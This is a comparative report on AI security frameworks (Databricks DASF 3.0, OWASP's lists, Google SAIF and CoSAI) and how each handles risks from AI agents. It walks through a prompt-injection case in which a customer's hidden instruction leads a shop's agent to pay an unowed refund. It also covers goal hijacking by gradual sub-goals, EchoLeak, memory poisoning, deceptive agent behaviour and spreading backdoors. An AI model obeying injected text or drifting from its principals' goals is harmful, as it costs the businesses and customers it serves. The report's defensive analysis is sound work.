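Because these controls are old, a company that already follows version 2.0 has started most of the work of protecting an agent. It still needs to apply the same permissions, isolation and logging to the agent, which matters more than buying something new.

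### Using the agent risk lists

Databricks lists audit logs (DASF 55) against 33 of the 35 agent risks. The exceptions are cascading hallucinations (13.5), in which one false statement leads to further errors, and overwhelmed reviewers (13.10). Logs are worth having almost everywhere, but a control listed against nearly every risk doesn't help a team choose between risks or decide what to do first. Logs also record actions without preventing them, so if an agent pays a false refund, the log shows the payment only after the money has gone.

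DASF 68, the managed MCP servers, is listed as a control for 19 of the 20 MCP risks. The reason is clear for some of them, since a company that uses a server run by Databricks doesn't have to trust an unknown maintainer. It is hard to see how a well-run server would correct a misleading dialog in the client (13.28) or install the client's missing updates (13.35). The control's description is mostly about convenience. An appendix gives the security benefit, which is that these servers enforce the customer's existing data permissions.

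The entry for DASF 66 has a more serious problem. It describes software for collecting user feedback on how well an application works, but both the paper and the launch post present the control as human approval before an agent takes a high-stakes action. Veuve and colleagues add that the control's design accounts for approval fatigue. A customer who clicks "not helpful" after a wrong refund hasn't approved or stopped the refund. A team could follow the entry exactly, mark the control as done, and still have an agent that takes high-stakes actions without human approval.

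DASF 66 is also listed against only six risks, which don't include tool misuse (13.2) or prompt injection (13.16), though approval would be an obvious defence against both. For the executive-pay example, Databricks recommends attribute-based access rules (DASF 57) and row filters (DASF 58), but neither is listed against any agent risk, so a team that works from the lists won't find them. It also recommends the prompt register (DASF 73) as a check on untrusted input, but the register manages the developer's instructions, and the input in the example came from the employee.

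A team should go through each list and mark which controls would stop the action, which would limit the damage and which would only record it. If none would stop the action, the team has to look elsewhere in the catalogue. For the furniture shop, that means adding row filters to the order lookup and building a real approval step for large refunds. Databricks' *Security framework for AI agents*, a later page, describes a product feature that fits the approval step, a policy that can allow a call, deny it or require approval. A company on another platform can write the same rule into the program that runs the agent's tool calls.

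In September 2026 that page still linked to version 3.0 as the latest, and there is no sign of a newer version. The compendium's introduction still described 12 components in May, two months after Databricks added a thirteenth. Databricks reserves the right to change the spreadsheet without notice, so a team that bases an audit on it should keep a dated copy.

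## Comparison with OWASP and Google SAIF, and adoption

DASF doesn't identify which risks are most likely, and it leaves out evasion attacks. Two other free catalogues, OWASP's several AI lists and Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), help with these gaps.

### OWASP's lists

OWASP publishes a separate list of ten risks for each kind of system. The best-known list covers applications built on large language models (LLMs), and OWASP (2026) published its latest edition in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the risks in this order: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption (requests that use up computing power or money), misinformation, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the index that a RAG system searches), and improper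 output handling.

For this edition, OWASP (2026) tested its experts' ranking against thousands of recorded incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection keeps first place although relatively few recorded incidents involve it. Such incidents may be underrecorded because a company can notice a data leak without ever finding the text that caused it. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that supports the list, thinks the ranking and the incident data match most clearly on excessive agency.

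The furniture shop could use this ranking to decide what to look at first. But the ranking covers the whole industry, and the shop's agent may have quite different tools and customers.

In December 2025 OWASP added a list of ten threats to AI agents, which more than 100 contributors developed over more than a year. Security Boulevard's *OWASP Project Publishes List of Top Ten AI Agent Threats* (2025) lists all ten, including goal hijacking, tool misuse, poisoned memory, cascading failures and rogue agents. OWASP (2025) connects several entries to real incidents. Its example of goal hijacking is EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data. DASF doesn't cite incidents for its 35 agent risks, so a security team that has to convince a sceptical manager will find OWASP's list more useful.

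The third list covers MCP, and OWASP still described the list as a beta in November 2026. One of its risks is the "shadow" MCP server, which employees set up without approval, often with default passwords. None of DASF's 35 agent risks specifically covers this. The gap matters because MCP servers are easy to build. In *Securing the Agentic AI Control Plane*, written for the nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance, Seifried (2025) reported more than 16,000 visible servers within eight months of the protocol's release. He also noted that people sometimes run a server without realising that they have taken on an IT job.

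### Google's SAIF and its move to CoSAI

SAIF describes how Google deals with AI risks in data, models, infrastructure and applications. Its risk map shows where each risk enters a system, how attackers exploit it and where developers can reduce it. A team can also fill in Google's *SAIF Risk Assessment* questionnaire and immediately get a report that lists the team's risks, explains why each applies and suggests controls. This takes less work than filtering DASF's spreadsheet.

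Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* lists only two risks. A rogue action is anything an agent does with its tools that doesn't match what the user wanted, whether because of its own mistake or an attack. Sensitive data disclosure is the agent revealing private or confidential information. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) names the same two risks and recommends several layers of defence.

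Google's two risks are outcomes, while most of DASF's 35 risks are causes of those outcomes. If the furniture shop's agent pays a false refund, Google calls it a rogue action whether the cause was poisoned memory, a misleading tool description or faulty reasoning. Google's two categories are easier to remember and to explain to a manager, but an engineer who has to prevent the next false refund still needs to know the cause.

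In September 2025 Google donated SAIF data, including the risk map, to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group and a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open. CoSAI promised in *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025) to keep updating and expanding the map. Google still runs its own SAIF site and assessments, so a team should note which version it used.

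CoSAI publishes the map as files that both people and programs can read. The map divides the system into data, infrastructure, model and application, and distinguishes companies that create models from those that only use them. It links its entries to MITRE ATLAS, the NIST AI RMF, OWASP's LLM list and STRIDE, Microsoft's method for identifying security threats to a system.

CoSAI gives much the same reason for its map as Khawaja and colleagues gave for DASF, namely that people pay too much attention to the model and too little to everything around it. Both divide up the whole system, but DASF divides it more finely. CoSAI's map also includes model evasion, so the bank with the fraud detector could start there.

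### How the three differ

| | DASF 3.0 | OWASP | SAIF and CoSAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | 13 components of an AI system | A list for each kind of application | Four areas: data, infrastructure, model, application |
| Number of risks | 97, of which 35 concern agents | 10 in each list | 2 in Google's agent assessment; CoSAI is expanding the full map |
| Data pipeline | 20 risks in data operations | A few broad entries in the LLM list | One of the four areas |
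| Controls | 73, numbered and linked to product instructions | Recommended mitigations for each risk | General controls, with a questionnaire to select them |
| Vendor | Databricks | None, but security companies sponsor the project | Google wrote it; CoSAI maintains the donated map |
| Revision | Databricks decides | Volunteers and experts draft and review | CoSAI updates the map in a public repository |

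DASF's clearest advantage is its coverage of the data pipeline. A bank worried about an employee relabeling fraudulent payments can find a separate entry for label flipping, alongside entries on access logs and versioned data. OWASP's LLM list has one entry for all data and model poisoning. OWASP also splits its advice between documents. Its guide to agent threats leaves general problems to the lists for web applications, APIs and language models, so a company has to combine the advice itself.

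SAIF comes closer to DASF on data governance. Google first asks whether a company may use the data for training at all, then recommends finding out where the sensitive data is and recording where it came from. DASF covers the same topics in its entries on legal limits, classification and lineage, but also attaches numbered controls.

Both vendors' frameworks favor their own products. DASF's instructions mostly lead to Databricks features, and Google Cloud recommends Google's Model Armor, Gemini and Apigee in its advice on SAIF. OWASP has no platform to sell, but it takes money from sponsors such as F5 and WitnessAI, and security companies benefit when OWASP draws attention to risks that their products address. Because OWASP has many sponsors and hundreds of contributors, no single company can easily use it to steer customers to its own product.

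Databricks can revise DASF whenever it likes, and has issued a major update about once a year. OWASP is slower where it needs agreement. Its MCP list has to go through a draft, a community review and a beta before the final version, while Databricks had 20 MCP risks in its catalogue by March 2026. Databricks' speed has led to errors in the catalogue, some of which outside reviewers would probably have caught.

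### Prompt injection in all three

Suppose a customer hides an instruction to pay a refund the shop doesn't owe in a message to the furniture shop's agent. The shop's team looks up prompt injection in each catalogue.

OWASP explains prompt injection best, by comparing it to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. In prompt injection, the model corresponds to the database and ordinary text to the command. Prompt injection is harder to defend against, though, because programmers can stop SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, and language models have no equally reliable way to separate the two.

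OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), the guide to agent threats, would also show the team how the attack develops in an agent. The attacker adds small sub-goals one at a time, so that the agent drifts from its purpose while its reasoning still looks sensible. One defence it suggests is a second model that monitors the agent and flags large departures from its goal. The shop would have to build this second model itself.

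Google's agent assessment covers whether the agent checks incoming requests for attacks and cleans its answers, and whether anyone has tested it against prompt injection. A team can answer these questions in minutes and see from any "no" what to do next. SAIF's list of controls is short, with three for prompt injection in a copy of the framework by LatticeFlow AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. Google Cloud adds that agents should carry the user's identity and strongly advises against service accounts, which are shared identities for software. The shop's refund tool could then check whether this customer is due a refund, regardless of the instructions in the message.

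DASF has separate entries for direct injection (9.1), indirect injection (9.9) and injection through MCP (13.16). Risk 9.1 has 14 controls and risk 13.16 has 18. The controls for 13.16 include limits on what an agent can reach (DASF 64), which the shop's team had to find for itself when it looked up risk 9.1. On Databricks, an administrator can follow links from these controls to particular settings. But DASF doesn't single out the few controls that would still help after the model has followed the attacker's instructions.

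A team that uses Databricks would probably get the most practical help from DASF, if someone on the team already understands the attack. For teams on other platforms, OWASP is a better starting point because its mitigations describe what a safeguard has to do without assuming a particular product.

### Fifteen risks taken from OWASP

Databricks took its first 15 agent risks, numbered 13.1 to 13.15, from OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025). *Agentic AI* first appeared in February 2025, about a year before DASF 3.0, and originally had 15 threats, T1 to T15. The DASF risks are in the same order.

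Fourteen of the names are identical to those in OWASP's December 2025 update. The exception is T9, which Databricks calls "Identity Spoofing & Impersonation". OWASP had added "Agent Identity Compromise" to that name. The shorter name also appears in securedgenai's newsletter summary of the original 15, in *Agent Security*. Nine of the descriptions match OWASP's word for word, apart from the form of one link, and most of the others share sentences with OWASP's.

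OWASP's licence allows reuse if the user gives credit and indicates changes. Databricks lists the OWASP guide among its resources and thanks OWASP in the acknowledgements, but its risk entries don't show which text is OWASP's. A reader could easily mistake all 35 "new" risks for Databricks' own findings. Because Databricks reused OWASP's text, the agreement between the two catalogues isn't independent confirmation that these are the right 15 risks.

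Databricks mainly added controls. Each of the 15 risks has 5 to 21 controls, all with DASF numbers that a customer may already know. Databricks also extended a few descriptions. For example, the entry on overwhelmed reviewers (13.10) now explains approval fatigue, and the entry on privilege compromise (13.3) mentions agents that inherit permissions from other agents.

Some of OWASP's content is missing from the DASF. OWASP's summary of T7, misaligned and deceptive behaviour, covers agents that develop harmful strategies "without direct malicious input", but risk 13.7 leaves this case out. OWASP's update also warns of "infectious backdoors", where one compromised agent spreads malicious logic to others, and Databricks doesn't mention them. However, the DASF entry on context spoofing (13.24) uses a sentence from T16, which OWASP added in the same update, so Databricks seems to have drawn on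 the update for some entries but not for others.

OWASP's mitigations fill two gaps in DASF's lists of controls. For memory poisoning, OWASP recommends checking what goes into the agent's memory and keeping snapshots so that staff can restore a clean version. DASF has no specific control for checking new memories. For overwhelmed reviewers, OWASP recommends automating low-risk decisions so that people can focus on risky ones. None of DASF's five controls for that risk does this. The numbering matches, so a team can read OWASP's T1 beside DASF's risk 13.1, T10 beside 13.10, and so on.

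The 20 MCP risks, ten for servers and ten for clients, may have a similar origin. In August 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance announced a top-ten list for each, and the DASF paper links to the site that hosts both lists. This is weaker evidence than matching text, but it suggests that Databricks' main contribution to the agent catalogue is the controls.

### Who uses DASF

Most of the evidence for DASF's adoption is that people have helped with it, promoted it or built something around it. These activities show interest, but a company can do any of them without applying the framework to its own systems.

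The acknowledgements for the agent extension name six people at Databricks and three outside it: Niels Heijmans of the software company Atlassian, Karol Piekarski of the credit bureau Experian, and Ben Johns of ComplyLeft. They are security practitioners whose comments are worth having, but their help with the paper does not show that their employers have adopted the extension.

Experian's connection to DASF goes beyond a name in the acknowledgements. In Databricks' 2026 conference talk *Enterprise AI Agent Security*, Piekarski presented DASF with Nishith Sinha, who leads AI security at Databricks. Piekarski gave a practitioner's reason for using it, saying that security teams need a checklist to see what they have missed before they deploy an agent. But the attack in the talk is on Social Gauge, the example agent from Databricks' guide to prompt injection, so the talk isn't a case study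 of an Experian system.

Sinha's account of his own work is better evidence of use, at least for individual controls. His team reviews Databricks' applications before launch, and he said it often finds agents running under a shared service identity instead of the user's own. Google also advises against this practice, which is some evidence that Databricks doesn't recommend its remedy only to sell a feature.

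OneTrust, which sells software for managing privacy and AI governance, announced a webinar with Databricks on putting DASF into practice. OneTrust's product managers were to show how its software assigns responsibility for parts of an AI system and collects evidence that controls are in place. OneTrust evidently expects some of its customers to want this, but the announcement is promotional material for both companies and doesn't name a customer that uses DASF this way.

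Databricks builds DASF into its documentation, workshops and tools. The Security Analysis Tool checks a customer's Databricks settings against the company's security recommendations. A tool like this can find a missing network restriction, but it can't easily judge whether a row filter hides the right rows. BlackIce is an open-source red-teaming kit that combines attack tools such as Garak. A team can run it each time an agent's code changes instead of hiring testers once a year. The talk's written summary credits BlackIce to Piekarski, but Sinha says in the talk that Databricks built it, so it isn't an example of a customer creating tools around DASF.

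These examples don't show how many companies use the framework. Even a download count would be a poor guide, because anyone can copy the compendium. OWASP reports more than 10,000 downloads of its 2026 LLM list in the first 48 hours and over 30,000 members on LinkedIn. Those figures show a large audience, but not how many people in it changed their practices.

OWASP has clearer links to public institutions than DASF does. OWASP (2025) names Apostol Vassilev of NIST and two people from the Alan Turing Institute among the reviewers of its agent list, whereas the three outside contributors to DASF's agent extension all work for companies. NIST also hosted a presentation in January 2026 by Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's work on agent security. These links do not make OWASP's list an official standard.

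Sinha said that Databricks introduced its controls gradually, ran BlackIce against them, and found that they blocked more than 90% of lethal trifecta attacks. This resembles the result in the company's guide to prompt injection, and it is encouraging that a few standard controls can block so many attacks. However, Sinha did not say how many attacks the team ran or what the successful ones achieved, and Databricks chose the attacks, the agent and the controls. A stronger test would have outside attackers target two copies of the same agent, one protected by a team using DASF and the other by an equally skilled team without it.
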